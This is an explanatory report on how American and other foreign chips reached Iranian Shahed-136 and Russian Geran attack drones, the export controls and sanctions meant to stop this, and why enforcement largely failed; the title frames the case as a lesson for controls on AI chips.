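# Western parts in Iranian Shahed drones, and what the case shows about controlling AI chips

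## The drone and the rules meant to keep foreign parts out of it

The Shahed-136 is a single-use Iranian attack drone. Its crew programs a route to a fixed target and launches it from the ground or a truck, and it explodes when it reaches the target. Russia began using it against Ukraine in the autumn of 2022. When investigators took the wreckage apart, they found that almost all the electronics came from companies outside Iran, many of them American, although the United States had restricted exports to Iran for decades. US controls on AI chips, the processors that train and run large AI models, face a related difficulty because they also must keep small, easily resold hardware away from buyers whom the law excludes.

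### The aircraft and its Russian versions

The drone is a small delta wing, about 3.5 metres long and 2.5 metres across, with a fibreglass and carbon-fibre skin. The version that first reached Ukraine had a 50-horsepower piston engine and a 118-pound (about 54-kilogram) warhead, according to *From Shahed to Geran*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The engine copies a German design, the Limbach L550E, but accounts differ on who made the copy. CSIS names an Iranian firm, Mado. *Iranian Drones in Ukraine Contain Western Brand Components*, published by the Institute for Science and International Security in October 2022, names a company in Beijing and describes the engine as an off-the-shelf part popular with civil aviation enthusiasts.

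Range estimates centre on 2,000 kilometres, enough to reach all of Ukraine from a suitable launch site. Payload estimates vary more. The Institute gave roughly 40 kilograms, while *A Closer Look at the Yelabuga UAV Factory* (Bermudez, Cha and Jun, 2026) gives up to 90, which fits the heavier warheads Russia added later better than it fits the original Iranian design.

The drone's cost is the least certain figure. The Institute repeated a "purported" cost of $20,000 to $30,000 per drone, but Russia probably paid much more at first. Its delegation to Iran reached a $1.75 billion production deal in late 2022, and Bermudez and colleagues describe a plan to produce about 6,000 drones. If the deal covered that whole plan, the price was about $290,000 per drone, including the technology and help with the factory.

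Russia received its first shipment in mid-August 2022. On 13 September Ukrainian forces recovered a wreck near Kupiansk, the first publicly documented use of the Shahed-136 in Ukraine. The Iranian aircraft had a Russian name, Geran-2, painted on it. Under the production deal, assembly then moved to Alabuga (also spelled Yelabuga), a special economic zone in Tatarstan, some 1,100 kilometres east of the Ukrainian border. The plan was for Iran to deliver 600 complete drones and for Alabuga to build about 1,300 more using its own airframes. Alabuga would also make the major components for the last 4,000 or so. Bermudez and colleagues cite reports that the plant now produces more than 5,500 drones a month.

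A second Russian plant, in Izhevsk, started production in 2023 and changed more of the design, largely to depend less on foreign parts. Its engineers installed a Russian satellite receiver and flight controller, though they also replaced the Iranian engine with Chinese copies of the same German model. Russia has since added radio links, cameras and jet engines, and in 2026 it introduced two models with new airframes, the Geran-4 and Geran-5.

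For export controls, where a drone was assembled matters more than its design. A chip in an Iranian-built Shahed had to reach Iran, while a chip in a Geran built at Alabuga may have come from Iran in a kit or reached Russia by another route. Russia has been under a separate set of controls since it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. The rules below are those that applied to Iran when the first drones came down.

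### Why it flies on commercial chips

The early drones had no link to an operator, so everything they needed to find a target had to be on board. A satellite receiver calculated the drone's position. When Ukraine jammed the satellite signal, an inertial measurement unit, which senses acceleration and rotation, kept the drone from straying too far. A flight controller, which in the Iranian version was a stack of eight circuit boards, compared the actual course with the planned one and moved the control surfaces to correct the difference. All of these parts need steady power at the right voltage, which the converters and regulators on the boards provide.

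None of this requires an advanced processor. In a 2023 interview with the United States Institute of Peace (USIP), Gregory Allen, a former US Defense Department official, gave three reasons for Iran's choice of American parts. The parts are reliable. They work with other makers' electronics, and extensive engineering documentation on how to use them saves Iranian engineers from designing their own solutions. They are also cheap and widely available, because manufacturers mass-produce them for industrial robots, airliners and consumer goods.

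Buying a few thousand foreign chips was easier for Iran than the alternatives. It could in principle make simple chips itself, but it would then have to smuggle in chip-making machinery, which is large and easier to trace than chips, and run a factory for a tiny market. Allen thought Chinese substitutes were also possible, though they would be somewhat more expensive or less reliable.

### The rules in force in autumn 2022

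A government can restrict an export because of what the item is, or because of where it is going, who will receive it or how it will be used. Ordinary chips are too common for most governments to restrict by type, so nearly all the rules that applied to the parts in a Shahed depended on destination, user or use. People can evade such rules through *diversion*, which means redirecting legally sold goods to a forbidden user or use. *Transshipment*, which means sending goods through a third country, is often legitimate, but it can hide their final destination.

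*Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations* (eCFR, 2012) contains the broadest rule, a US trade embargo whose core dates from 1995. The embargo covers almost all goods. Without authorisation, nobody may export them from the United States to Iran, and no US person may supply them to Iran from anywhere else. The ban also covers a sale in a third country if the seller knows, or has reason to know, that the goods are "intended specifically" for Iran.

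The embargo is looser for foreign resellers. A non-American company that re-exports American goods breaks it only if the goods needed an export licence for Iran under a separate US rule and the company knows or has reason to know that they are meant for Iran. Even then, American parts inside a foreign-made product are exempt if they make up less than a tenth of its value. A foreign navigation module with a few cheap American chips in it could well be exempt, though the Commerce Department's own rules might still apply.

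**Sanctions on the manufacturer.** The Iran Aircraft Manufacturing Industrial Company, or HESA, builds the Shahed series. The US Treasury sanctioned it on 17 September 2008 because Iran's defence ministry owned or controlled it and because it had supported the Revolutionary Guards. The announcement, *Treasury Designates Iranian Military Firms* (2008), already described HESA's work on drones. Since then, US persons have been barred from dealing with the company, whatever the goods.

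Whether this rule applies depends on who the other party is, and a seller can check that only against the names on the order. By 2022 HESA was also trading as Shahin Co., according to US Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Multinational Network Supporting Iran's UAV and Military Aircraft Production* (2023). Checking for both names would still miss a distributor in a third country that was buying for stock.

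The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) and keeps a list of controlled items. Anything that is subject to the regulations but not on the list is designated EAR99, as BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* explains. An American-made chip stays subject to the regulations wherever in the world it goes, but this alone does not mean that anyone needs a licence to sell it. An EAR99 item needs a licence only if it is going to an embargoed country, a barred user or a forbidden use. *Tracking the Components of Missiles and UAVs Used by Russia in Ukraine* (Hayes, 2025) reports that some of the American electronics in the wrecks are EAR99. Hayes wrote the report with Conflict Armament Research (CAR), a British organisation that documents weapons in war zones.

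Lawmakers foresaw that unlisted goods would end up in weapons, so they added **catch-all controls**, which require a licence for an unlisted item when the exporter knows of a forbidden use or the authorities have told the exporter of one. The American version for drones, in eCFR's *Restrictions on certain rocket systems*, fits the Shahed closely. It applies to any item under the EAR, including EAR99 items, if the seller knows it will be used to develop, produce or repair a drone with a range of at least 300 kilometres in a listed country. A 2008 US government checklist, *rocket systems and unmanned air vehicles check*, names Iran as one of these countries. A seller who knows that the part is for a drone in such a country but cannot find out the drone's range also needs a licence. The rule also binds foreign resellers of American goods.

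The EU's version, Article 4 of Regulation 2021/821, covers unlisted items that may be used in nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, for military purposes in a country under an arms embargo, or as parts for military goods that left an EU state without permission. CAR's investigators consider it narrow because it focuses on where the user is and does little about a buyer who changes the stated use. Hayes also points out that the EU's definition of an arms embargo leaves out its own embargo on China, which predates the Union.

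On paper, the law already covered the ordinary chip in the Iranian drone. But the catch-all applies to a sale only if the manufacturer knows who will use the chip and in what, or has been warned by the authorities. A manufacturer that sells through distributors seldom has that knowledge.

**The Missile Technology Control Regime.** This 1987 arrangement does base its controls on the item being exported. Its member states agree on a common list of missile and drone technology and control its export under their own laws; the regime is informal and not legally binding. Category I covers complete rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres, along with their major subsystems. Member states should nearly always refuse to export these. Category II includes systems that can travel at least 300 kilometres but carry a smaller payload, along with related equipment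 and materials, and leaves member states more discretion.

The Shahed flies more than six times the threshold distance but carries only about a tenth of the threshold payload, so it falls into Category II. That classification applies to the drone as a whole. CAR's preliminary analysis suggests that very few of the parts from documented Shaheds met the regime's technical thresholds. China never formally joined the regime, though it said it would restrict missile exports along the same lines.

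PL9009, a British export control left over from the Iran–Iraq war of the 1980s, covers aircraft, engines, avionics and drone recovery systems, but only when they are bound for Iran. Hayes observes that many British firms that do not trade with Iran treat these goods as uncontrolled, which is legal but leaves their customers unaware of the restriction. PL9009 does not cover general-purpose electronics.

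In 2015, UN Security Council Resolution 2231 endorsed the nuclear agreement under which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. The resolution also restricted transfers of technology that Iran could use for systems capable of delivering nuclear weapons, using the Missile Technology Control Regime's list. The Institute for Science and International Security argued in 2022 that Iran's deliveries of Shaheds to Russia broke this embargo because the drone's range put it on the list. Iran denied supplying any drones. The argument is good for finished drones leaving Iran but much weaker for common chips entering it, because so few of those chips were on the list.

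The missile-related restrictions expired on 18 October 2023, as the resolution had originally specified. France, Germany and the United Kingdom carried nuclear-related sanctions over into their own law, and in August 2025 they triggered the "snapback", a procedure for restoring the older UN sanctions. The measures that returned that September included an arms embargo and limits on trade in items with missile uses, according to *UN Arms Embargo, Other Sanctions Reimposed on Iran Over Nuclear Programme* (Nichols, 2025).

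The UN Secretariat holds that the sanctions did return. Russia and China hold that the snapback never took effect, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*. The Council never managed to appoint the panel of experts that was to monitor compliance, and on 17 September 2026 Russia and China vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate, as Nichols (2026) reported in *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*. The United States is now seeking a new monitoring body, according to Massoud (2026) in *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*.

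### One microcontroller, three sales

Suppose an American company makes a microcontroller, a simple computer on a single chip, of the kind that runs a washing machine. Early in 2022 the company ships 5,000 of them to a distributor in Hong Kong. It needs no export licence to do so. The chip is an EAR99 item, which means it is on no control list, Hong Kong is not under embargo, and the distributor is not under sanctions. Nobody has mentioned a drone, and because the distributor buys chips to keep in stock and resells them to hundreds of customers, the company has no reason to think that these are meant specifically for Iran.

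The distributor sells 500 of the chips to a trading company in mainland China. The chips are still American goods under American regulations, but by the same reasoning this sale needs no licence either.

The diversion happens when the trading company sells the chips on to Iran, knowing they are for HESA's drone production. The chips are the same as before, but this delivery is illegal under the catch-all control because they fall under the EAR, Iran is in the listed group of countries, and the drone flies well over 300 kilometres. The trader needed a licence, and BIS must refuse one if the goods would make a material contribution to such a drone. If the American company had known of the plan at the outset, its own shipment to Hong Kong would have broken the embargo.

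The law itself did little to stop a trader who knew that the chips were going to an electronics shop in Tehran but knew nothing of drones. The catch-all does not apply to such a trader. The embargo applies to a non-American reseller only if the goods needed a licence for Iran under a separate rule, and in autumn 2022 an EAR99 chip with no known military use generally did not. BIS added such a requirement for certain EAR99 items, including electronics, in February 2023, five months after the wreck at Kupiansk.

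## What investigators found inside the drones

Investigators had to work out who made the parts and when before anyone could say which of these rules had failed. This is slow when the part is a chip a few millimetres wide in a drone that has crashed or exploded.

### How a teardown works

CAR has worked with the Ukrainian authorities since 2018. Hayes describes how its field teams photograph each part in place, record the markings and enter them in a database. The useful markings are the brand, the model and batch numbers and the date of manufacture. Oshuev and Berdnyk (2026) report in *Ukraine war* that the markings on a transistor may be legible only under a microscope. In *Western-Made Parts in Russian Drones*, Daly (2026) compared two Russian-built drones and found that many of the markings had been deliberately damaged, so analysts could identify several parts only by forensic reconstruction.

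Many chips carry a four-digit *date code*, in which the first two digits give the year of manufacture and the last two the week. Yurchenko (2026), in *Freshly made European, American components found in Russian drones attacking Ukraine*, describes a diode from a drone that Ukraine shot down in August 2026. The diode was marked 2607, so it was made in the seventh week of 2026, in mid-February. A part can't have been sold before it was made, so a recent code rules out an old stockpile as the source. An old code proves much less, because a distributor may have kept the part for years.

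The investigators then send the manufacturer a trace request, in which they list the part's markings and ask who bought it. CAR sent more than 1,500 of these requests between February 2022 and April 2025, for parts from Russian, Iranian and North Korean missiles and drones. A good reply names the first buyer. One such reply linked a Japanese part in a Shahed to a batch sold in 2017. But companies and governments often reply that the part was not under export control when it was sold. Many cheap parts also have no serial number, so individual parts are hard to trace.

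### The first counts

The October 2022 survey by the Institute for Science and International Security relied on public photographs and videos of wrecks, which seldom show the markings on a circuit board. It mostly identified engines and other aircraft parts, and traced their makers or designs to Austria, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States.

Investigators from Conflict Armament Research (CAR) visited Ukraine from 2 to 5 November 2022 and examined the wreckage of one Shahed-131 (a smaller relative of the Shahed-136), two Shahed-136s and one Mohajer-6, a reusable Iranian drone that carries guided missiles. CAR's *Dissecting Iranian Drones Employed by Russia in Ukraine* (2022) concludes that all four came from Iran. FlightGlobal reported that the investigators had compared six physical features of the drones with those of Iranian drones that CAR had documented in the Middle East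 since 2017. The older drones used hobbyists' autopilots and cruder circuit boards, whereas the new ones had high-end chips and military-quality motion sensors.

Investigators found about 500 components in the four aircraft, representing some 200 models from more than 70 manufacturers in 13 countries. US-based companies accounted for 82% of the components, a figure The Jerusalem Post mistakenly printed as a share of the manufacturers. The 82% covers the Mohajer-6 as well as the Shahed.

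CAR withheld the manufacturers' names, but a Ukrainian intelligence assessment that CNN obtained in January 2023 listed many of them. Ukrainian analysts removed 52 components from one Iranian-built Shahed-136, and 40 appeared to come from 13 American companies, according to CTV News' *CNN Exclusive*, a reprint of CNN's report. Texas Instruments made nearly two dozen, including microcontrollers and voltage regulators. The drone also contained a GPS module from Hemisphere GNSS, a microprocessor from NXP USA, and circuit-board parts from Analog Devices and Onsemi. The other 12 components came from companies in Canada, Switzerland, Japan, Taiwan and China, including the Swiss firm u-blox.

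CNN wrote to every company on the list, and six replied. Texas Instruments said it sold nothing into Russia, Belarus or Iran, and Onsemi said it did not sell there even indirectly. U-blox said military use of its products in Russia breached its conditions of sale. The German chipmaker Infineon, which owns one of the American brands in the drone, conceded that it was difficult to control resale throughout a product's lifetime. These replies are probably true. Hayes reports no evidence that any manufacturer sent drone parts directly to Iran, or to Russia after the invasion, or knew about the military use before the sale. But resellers can still supply a company's parts to Iran when the company itself sells nothing there.

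In August 2023 the KSE Institute, part of the Kyiv School of Economics, widened the sample to other drones. *Foreign Components in Russian Military Drones* (Bilousova, Zagrebelska and colleagues, 2023) covers 174 foreign components from the Shahed-131 and Shahed-136, the Lancet (a Russian attack drone) and the Orlan-10 (a Russian reconnaissance drone). American-owned companies made 120 of them, or 69%. Japan followed with 15, Switzerland with 14 and Taiwan with 9, while China had only 5. Texas Instruments made 19 of the 57 types of part that the paper lists for the Shahed-136.

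A larger CAR sample can show how much of a drone is foreign, which the KSE Institute's count cannot because it included only foreign parts. Hayes reports on nearly 2,000 components from 20 Shahed-136-pattern drones (the Iranian aircraft and the Russian versions) that CAR documented between 2022 and 2024. Investigators identified the brand of more than 1,400 components, and all but 15 of these came from companies in 13 countries other than Iran and Russia.

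Almost 600 components have no known maker, and some of them may be Iranian or Russian. CAR has identified an Iranian company, Sarmad Electronic Sepahan, as the maker of two types of component in the drones. But even if every unidentified part were Iranian or Russian, about 70% of the sample would still be foreign. Russia's missiles depend less on imports, since Russian companies made about a third of the components CAR documented in them.

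### Why the American share varies so much

StateWatch's *Sanctions and capabilities of the Russian Federation* (2025) uses Ukrainian military intelligence's public database of weapon parts. Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Three Types of Shahed Drones Against Ukraine* gives figures from Serhiy Kyslytsia, Ukraine's first deputy foreign minister, for each factory's version of the drone.

| Source | What the analysts counted | American share |
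|---|---|---|
| Conflict Armament Research | About 500 components from four Iranian-built drones, November 2022 | 82% |
| CTV News | 52 components from one Iranian-built Shahed-136 | 77% |
| Bilousova and colleagues | 174 foreign components from Shahed, Lancet and Orlan-10 drones | 69% |
| StateWatch | About 300 components in the Ukrainian database, second half of 2024 | 57% |
| Hayes | All components CAR documented in Iranian drones and North Korean missiles in Ukraine | 48% |
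| Militarnyi | 105 imported components, Iranian-built Shahed | 38% |
| Militarnyi | 112 imported components, Izhevsk-built version | 36% |
| Militarnyi | 294 imported components, Alabuga-built version | 34% |

The table is weak evidence of a steady decline in the US share of parts. StateWatch says the share "decreased" to 57% from CAR's 82%, but the two organisations collect parts in different ways, and by late 2024 Russia was building the drones itself.

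The 48% is low partly because it is a percentage of all the components CAR documented, including those with no identifiable maker. If the same share was unidentified as in the 20-drone sample, 48% of all components would be roughly two-thirds of the identifiable ones, close to the KSE Institute's figure.

Where the drones were built does not explain the gap either. Kyslytsia's figures for the American share differ by only four percentage points between Iranian-built and Alabuga-built drones. Yet the Ukrainian assessment from the winter of 2022–23 put the American share of an Iranian-built Shahed at 77%, about twice Kyslytsia's figure for the same version. Either Iran replaced many American parts between the two estimates, or the analysts were counting different things.

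The shift towards Chinese parts is probably real. In a Geran-2 found in May 2025, Chinese electronics made up 60–65% of the total and American ones fell to second place for the first time, according to Romanenko (2025), in *Share of Chinese electronics in Shahed drones grows to 65%*. A Ukrainian intelligence official told Oshuev and Berdnyk that the American share had been as high as 80% in some Shahed-136s in 2023. These figures come from one agency, which makes the comparison somewhat safer, but both of the official's numbers were maximums for some drones, not averages.

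Each country's count also depends on how analysts assign parts to countries. Kyslytsia counts 120 of the 294 imported parts in the Alabuga drone as coming from China and Taiwan combined, and 100 from the United States. Kyiv Independent's *Investigation*, drawing on an intelligence report with the same total, puts American parts first. Both can be right if more than 20 of the 120 parts were Taiwanese, which would leave fewer than 100 from China. CNN's report counts the NXP microprocessor as American, while the KSE Institute lists NXP as Dutch.

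All these counts go by brand or company headquarters, which doesn't show where a chip was made. Many chip companies only design their products and pay a factory in another country to make them. This makes the American share weaker evidence of how many parts US export rules cover. The rules described above follow American-made goods around the world, but a chip with an American brand may have come from a factory in Asia.

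Some parts also carry false brands. CAR has confirmed with manufacturers that certain components were counterfeit. Bosch told Oshuev and Berdnyk that a fuel pump in the Ukrainian database was not its product. Militarnyi's *Russian Geran-2 Drones Almost Entirely Assembled from Western Components* reports that two other German companies, REMA and Diotec, said the same of parts in photographs that journalists showed them. Counterfeiters have good reason to copy well-known brands, so these counts probably overstate the Western share somewhat, but nobody can estimate from them by how much.

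Investigators see only some of the wreckage that Ukrainian forces recover, and a drone that hit its target leaves less to examine than one that landed intact. Findings can differ even between two drones of the same model. American brands accounted for most of the foreign parts in the Geran-4 that Yurchenko describes, but Militarnyi's *Defence Intelligence of Ukraine Finds Extensive Western Components in Russian Geran-4 Drone* reports that most of the identified parts in another Geran-4 were Chinese.

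### Which parts matter

Component counts don't show which parts matter most, because a diode counts the same as a navigation module. The intelligence report seen by the Kyiv Independent describes the European parts in the Alabuga drone as "less numerous but critical", especially in navigation and power supply. One rough measure of importance is the Common High Priority List, in which Western governments and Japan identify goods at high risk of diversion to Russian weapons. Companies use the list to guide their checks, but it is not a control list. CAR's preliminary analysis placed more than 25% of the components from Shahed-136-pattern drones in the list's top tier, which covers chips that Russia needs for precision weapons and that few companies make.

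A part's price and rarity are poor guides to its importance. Ukrainian intelligence told Oshuev and Berdnyk that the control system of every Geran from the Geran-2 onwards uses eight to twelve German transistors, of a kind also found in household appliances. Russia's reported target of 40,000 Geran-2s a year would require almost half a million of them. Infineon, the main German brand in the wrecks, makes about 30 billion chips a year, so the drones would need about one in every 60,000, too few to make much difference to its sales. At the other extreme, TechRadar's *Ukraine claims it found over 5,000 foreign-made components* (2026) reports that the 5,816 foreign parts Ukraine had identified in 202 Russian weapon systems by August 2026 included an Nvidia computing module.

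The engine counts as only one part in any tally, but the drone cannot fly without it. The Institute for Science and International Security named the Beijing company MicroPilot as the maker of this Limbach copy, which MicroPilot sells as the MD550. Limbach had opened a Chinese subsidiary in 2012, but the Institute could not establish whether MicroPilot had licensed the design or obtained it another way.

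Conflict Armament Research (CAR) had long suspected that Mado, the Iranian firm that CSIS names, made the engines, but those it had examined bore no unique identifying marks. By April 2023 it had better evidence, and its *New Evidence Confirms Identity of Iranian Drone Engine Maker* (2023) names Mado as the producer of engines from Shahed-136s in Ukraine. This is stronger than an identification from pictures. It does not rule out the use of engines from the Chinese company MicroPilot in other drones. According to Frontelligence's *Shaheds, Dollars, and Beijing*, a Ukrainian officer reported in 2023 that Russian-built Geran-2s had begun using MicroPilot's engine instead of Mado's.

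Mado most likely supplied the engines for the Iranian-built drones, and MicroPilot those for at least some of the Russian-built ones. The Kyiv Independent describes a Chinese-made MD550 engine in an Izhevsk drone that landed in Ukraine in 2025. The engine contained a Bosch spark plug, which Bosch says its Chinese factories made in the summer of 2024 and sold in China. A count of parts by brand would list that spark plug as German.

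### Old stock or new supply

Of the components CAR could date in November 2022, 81% were made after 2017 and 56% after 2020, FlightGlobal reported. The drone makers were therefore probably not just using up stocks from before the controls. That explanation was already weak for Iran, because the US embargo was decades old.

Stockpiling was a more plausible explanation for Russia, which faced much tighter controls only from February 2022. In *Ukraine war* (Liboreiro, 2022), Damien Spleeters of CAR said that Russia had expected sanctions and had built up stocks before the invasion, but that "those stocks are finite". If Russia had been relying on these stocks, the parts in its weapons should have grown steadily older. But in March 2023, CAR's investigators found that some components in Russian weapons had been made after the invasion.

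Conflict Armament Research's *Understanding the Short Life Cycle of a Shahed UAV* (2023) describes a voltage converter found in an Iranian-built Shahed-136. A company in China made the converter between 9 and 15 January 2023. Ukrainian forces recovered the drone on 22 April, and the organisation's investigators found the converter ten days later. In about 14 weeks, the part had left its factory, reached Iran, been built into a drone and arrived in Ukraine. Iran was clearly buying parts as it built drones. But the converter was Chinese, so by itself it does not show that new Western chips were reaching Iran.

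Later wrecks of drones built in Russia do show this. Daly reports that a Geran-2 that struck Ivano-Frankivsk on 24 March 2026 contained an Analog Devices chip from November 2025 and parts from STMicroelectronics and Infineon from earlier in 2025. The Geran-4 with the 2607 diode, which was built at Alabuga, came down over Kyiv Oblast on 12 August 2026 with nearly 100 foreign components. Yurchenko could date 12 of them using the Ukrainian intelligence report: seven from 2026, three from 2025 and two from 2024.

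Only 12 of the nearly 100 parts in the Geran-4 could be dated, and the others could be older. Old stock does still turn up. Rheinmetall, a German arms and car-parts group, told Oshuev and Berdnyk that fuel pumps from July 2020 had reached Russia. But none of the 12 dated parts was from before the war, and one chip was from 2026, so it could not have come from a 2022 stockpile.

The diode carried the brand of Vishay, an American company. Vishay told Yurchenko and her colleagues that it had blocked all shipments to Russia in February 2022, but it did not explain how the part got there. If the marking is genuine, the diode went from the factory to a Russian drone over Ukraine in about six months.

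## How the parts reached the drones and where the controls broke

Most manufacturers, like Vishay, can identify a part's first buyer but not its later owners. Diversion typically happens after that first sale, often at the distributor level, according to tracing work reported by Hayes.

### Who knows what along the chain

A part typically passes from its manufacturer to an authorised distributor, then a reseller, then a trading company or front company (one that hides the real buyer) in a third country, and finally the factory in Iran or Russia that builds the drone. Gregory Allen gave USIP a similar reconstruction, in which the early sales are legal and go to reputable buyers, and a smuggler or shell company appears only at the fourth or fifth transfer.

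Manufacturers vet their direct customers and can refuse to sell to them. Hayes notes that manufacturers often have information that would expose an illicit purchase. But the suspicious order usually goes to a distributor, who typically doesn't have that information.

The distributor knows who its customer is and which end user the customer names. It could check that this end user exists and has a use for the part. But for a small order of cheap chips, a thorough check may cost more than the sale is worth.

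A reseller further along the supply chain may be a small shop or a website. The US catch-all rule still applies to an American part at this stage, but it depends on what the reseller knows about the buyer and the part's intended use, and the reseller has no commercial reason to ask. A visit from a US export officer could show whether the business is genuine.

The trading company is usually the first owner to know the real destination. UNITED24 Media's *Western Components Helped Iranian Shahed Drones Reach Cyprus, Dubai, and Beyond* describes shell companies in Turkey, the United Arab Emirates, Central Asia and the South Caucasus that buy parts as "general-purpose electronics" and resell them, sometimes in small batches. Customs officers and banks could still stop the goods or the payment, but they see only a small consignment of ordinary electronics.

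The companies most likely to obey an export rule own the part early, when they know least about its eventual use. The traders who know what it will be used for are often in countries that don't enforce the rule. Hayes reports that most of the intermediaries in the cases CAR investigated had no direct link to the Iranian, Russian or North Korean authorities and were simply trading for profit.

CAR traced hundreds of component supply chains from different manufacturers, and many led to the same few large distributors. Stricter checks at those companies could affect many kinds of part at once. A company that sells a large share of the world's chips will appear in many traces anyway, so the finding doesn't show that these distributors were unusually careless.

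### A Japanese part and a Hong Kong servomotor

In 2023 CAR's investigators found a Japanese component in the wreckage of a Shahed-136 in Ukraine. The manufacturer confirmed that UN experts had already seen the same model in drones used against Saudi Arabia in 2019 by the Houthis, a Yemeni movement that Iran arms. The parts came from one production batch, which went to a company in Hong Kong in 2017. The stated end user was an electronics firm in China.

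A seller in 2017 had no obvious reason to refuse this order. The Hong Kong company was not yet under the multilateral sanctions it faces now. A call to the Chinese firm might have shown whether it really wanted the parts, but a firm involved in the scheme would have said yes. The discovery in the Houthi drones came two years too late to stop the batch, but it could still have served as a warning about later orders for the same model, three years before the first Shahed-136 came down in Ukraine.

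A US sanctions case shows the last step of the supply chain, which the Japanese trace does not establish. The U.S. Treasury Department's *Treasury Sanctions Transnational Procurement Network Supporting Iran's One-Way Attack UAV Program*, from September 2023, concerns servomotors, the small motors that move a drone's control surfaces. An Iranian company, Pishgam Electronic Safeh, bought thousands of them for the Revolutionary Guards' aerospace force. The seller, Hongkong Himark, filled orders worth more than $1 million, and its representative falsified invoices to hide the Iranian customer.

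Two Turkish firms handled payments, which gave Pishgam access to the US and international financial systems. A wholesaler in the Emirates shipped the goods through Dubai. One of the servomotors turned up in a Shahed-136 shot down in Ukraine.

Himark knew who its customer was, so asking it to vet buyers more carefully would have achieved nothing. Banks and customs officers had a better chance of stopping the trade, but they had to rely on paperwork the seller had falsified. The Treasury sanctioned the network only after investigators had obtained the part.

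Three months later the Treasury sanctioned ten more companies (*Treasury Targets Procurement Network Across Middle East and East Asia*). One of them, an Indonesian hobby business, had arranged shipments of at least 100 servomotors for Pishgam. Another, with offices in Malaysia and Hong Kong, had bought thousands of servomotors and tried to help a separate Iranian network get more. The announcement doesn't date these sales, so the companies may have been selling alongside Himark rather than replacing it, but Iran clearly had more than one source.

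A front company can also buy directly from the manufacturer. In July 2026 a Boston jury convicted Mahdi Sadeghi, an employee of the American chipmaker Analog Devices, on three of five charges. According to the U.S. Justice Department's *Massachusetts Man Convicted of Violating U.S. Sanctions Against Iran*, Sadeghi's associate Mohammad Abedini ran an Iranian company that made navigation units for the Revolutionary Guards' drones. Abedini set up a front company in Switzerland, which signed a development contract with Analog Devices and obtained motion sensors with Sadeghi's help. Prosecutors said Analog Devices did not know the parts would go on to Iran, the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 reported in *伊朗裔工程師涉非法出口敏感技術至伊朗 美國陪審團裁定三項罪名成立* (2026).

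The defence argued that the Swiss company was not a front and that nobody had proved the parts reached Iran, according to ABC News' *US citizen is found guilty of helping export tech to Iran* (2026). Court documents link Abedini's navigation units to the Shahed that killed three American soldiers in Jordan in January 2024, but the judge kept that evidence from the jury. The verdict therefore establishes that Sadeghi broke the sanctions, but doesn't connect any particular sensor to a particular drone.

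Putting a part on a control list does not guarantee that it stays out of Iran either. The US Justice Department's *DOJ Unseals Charges Against Iranian and Chinese Nationals for Procurement Fraud* concerns converters and amplifiers that were on the US list. Prosecutors allege that in 2015 two men got an unwitting French company to buy some of the converters from an American firm. A division of that company then shipped them to Hong Kong, and from there they went to Iran. The indictment became public in December 2023, eight years after the shipments.

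### How parts reached the Russian factory

Alabuga could get parts through Iran or directly from other suppliers. Sahara Thunder, a front company run by Iran's defence ministry, worked on the Iranian route. The US Treasury sanctioned it in April 2024 for helping to finance the sale of thousands of Shahed-136s to Russia and set up production at Alabuga.

Hayes cites leaked emails from February 2023 indicating that Sahara Thunder agreed to supply Alabuga with components and metals. Russia paid through an intermediary in the Emirates, partly in gold. Ships carried the more advanced components across the Caspian Sea, switching off their tracking equipment and avoiding inspections. Neither the Russian nor the Iranian government wanted to stop this trade, so Western controls could affect it only before the parts reached Iran.

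The Ukrainian government described those earlier routes in "Barrage deaths", a 47-page report it sent to the G7 governments in August 2023. Boffey (2023), in *Revealed*, cites the report's claim, based on customs data, that nearly all of Iran's imports "originated" in six countries: Costa Rica, India, Kazakhstan, Turkey, Uzbekistan and Vietnam. The list omits China, Hong Kong and the Emirates, although the Japanese part and the servomotors went through Hong Kong.

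One explanation may be that "originated" can mean either where goods were made or where they were last shipped from. Customs data also depend on honest declarations, and Himark's invoices were dishonest. The list is reasonable evidence that Iran bought through many countries, but it does not reliably show which of them mattered most.

Russia's own purchases were more open. A 2024 report by Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, found that more than 80% of the semiconductors Russia had bought since the invasion came directly from China, mostly through normal trade, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US, Allies Should Crack Down on Chinese Chip Suppliers to Russia*. Such sales are usually illegal under US law, but the Chinese government tolerates them. Some shippers to Russia merely added "not for military use" to the customs description.

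The engine reached Russia in much the same way. By 2017 a Chinese company had bought all of Limbach's German parent, according to Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Supply Chain Ecosystem Behind Iran's Drone Campaign*. When Russia began building its own version of the drone, Limbach's Chinese branch sold it engines. Iran Watch's *The Cat’s Out of the Bag* argues that the 2024 sanctions on the branch came too late, because it presumably already had the designs and knowledge to carry on.

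### Why so little was stopped

Much of the difficulty in controlling these parts comes from how ordinary they are. In January 2025 CAR asked a European manufacturer about a signal relay from a North Korean missile. The company replied that the relay had many civilian uses, and that it made the part in bulk without serial numbers and sold it through several distributors. It could not trace later sales, some of which took place online. The same is true of most of the chips in a Shahed.

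Front companies are another weakness. They are quick to create, and Hong Kong does not require a company to have a physical office there or an owner who lives there. CNN's *A single Iranian attack drone found to contain parts* cites experts who say Western governments can take years to uncover a front company. Until then, the company is not on any sanctions list, so a distributor that checks every customer against the lists will find nothing wrong.

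Sanctions also differ between governments. Frontelligence notes that the United States, the EU and Ukraine have sanctioned Alabuga's Chinese suppliers, but "rarely in unison." Hayes gives the example of JSC Morion, a Russian maker of oscillators found in Russian missiles and drones. Morion has been under both US and EU sanctions, but it still imports goods through a Chinese company that the US has sanctioned and the EU has not. In many other countries, the authorities cannot stop a shipment of unlisted parts, because their law has no catch-all rule.

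Enforcement is thin for the size of the trade. In *Statement of Kevin J. Kurland*, Kurland (2024) told the US Senate that BIS had made more than 1,500 checks on foreign buyers and users in 2023, its most ever. It had 11 export control officers in nine cities abroad. By comparison, STMicroelectronics, one of the chipmakers whose parts were in the drones, told Boffey that it worked with more than 200,000 customers.

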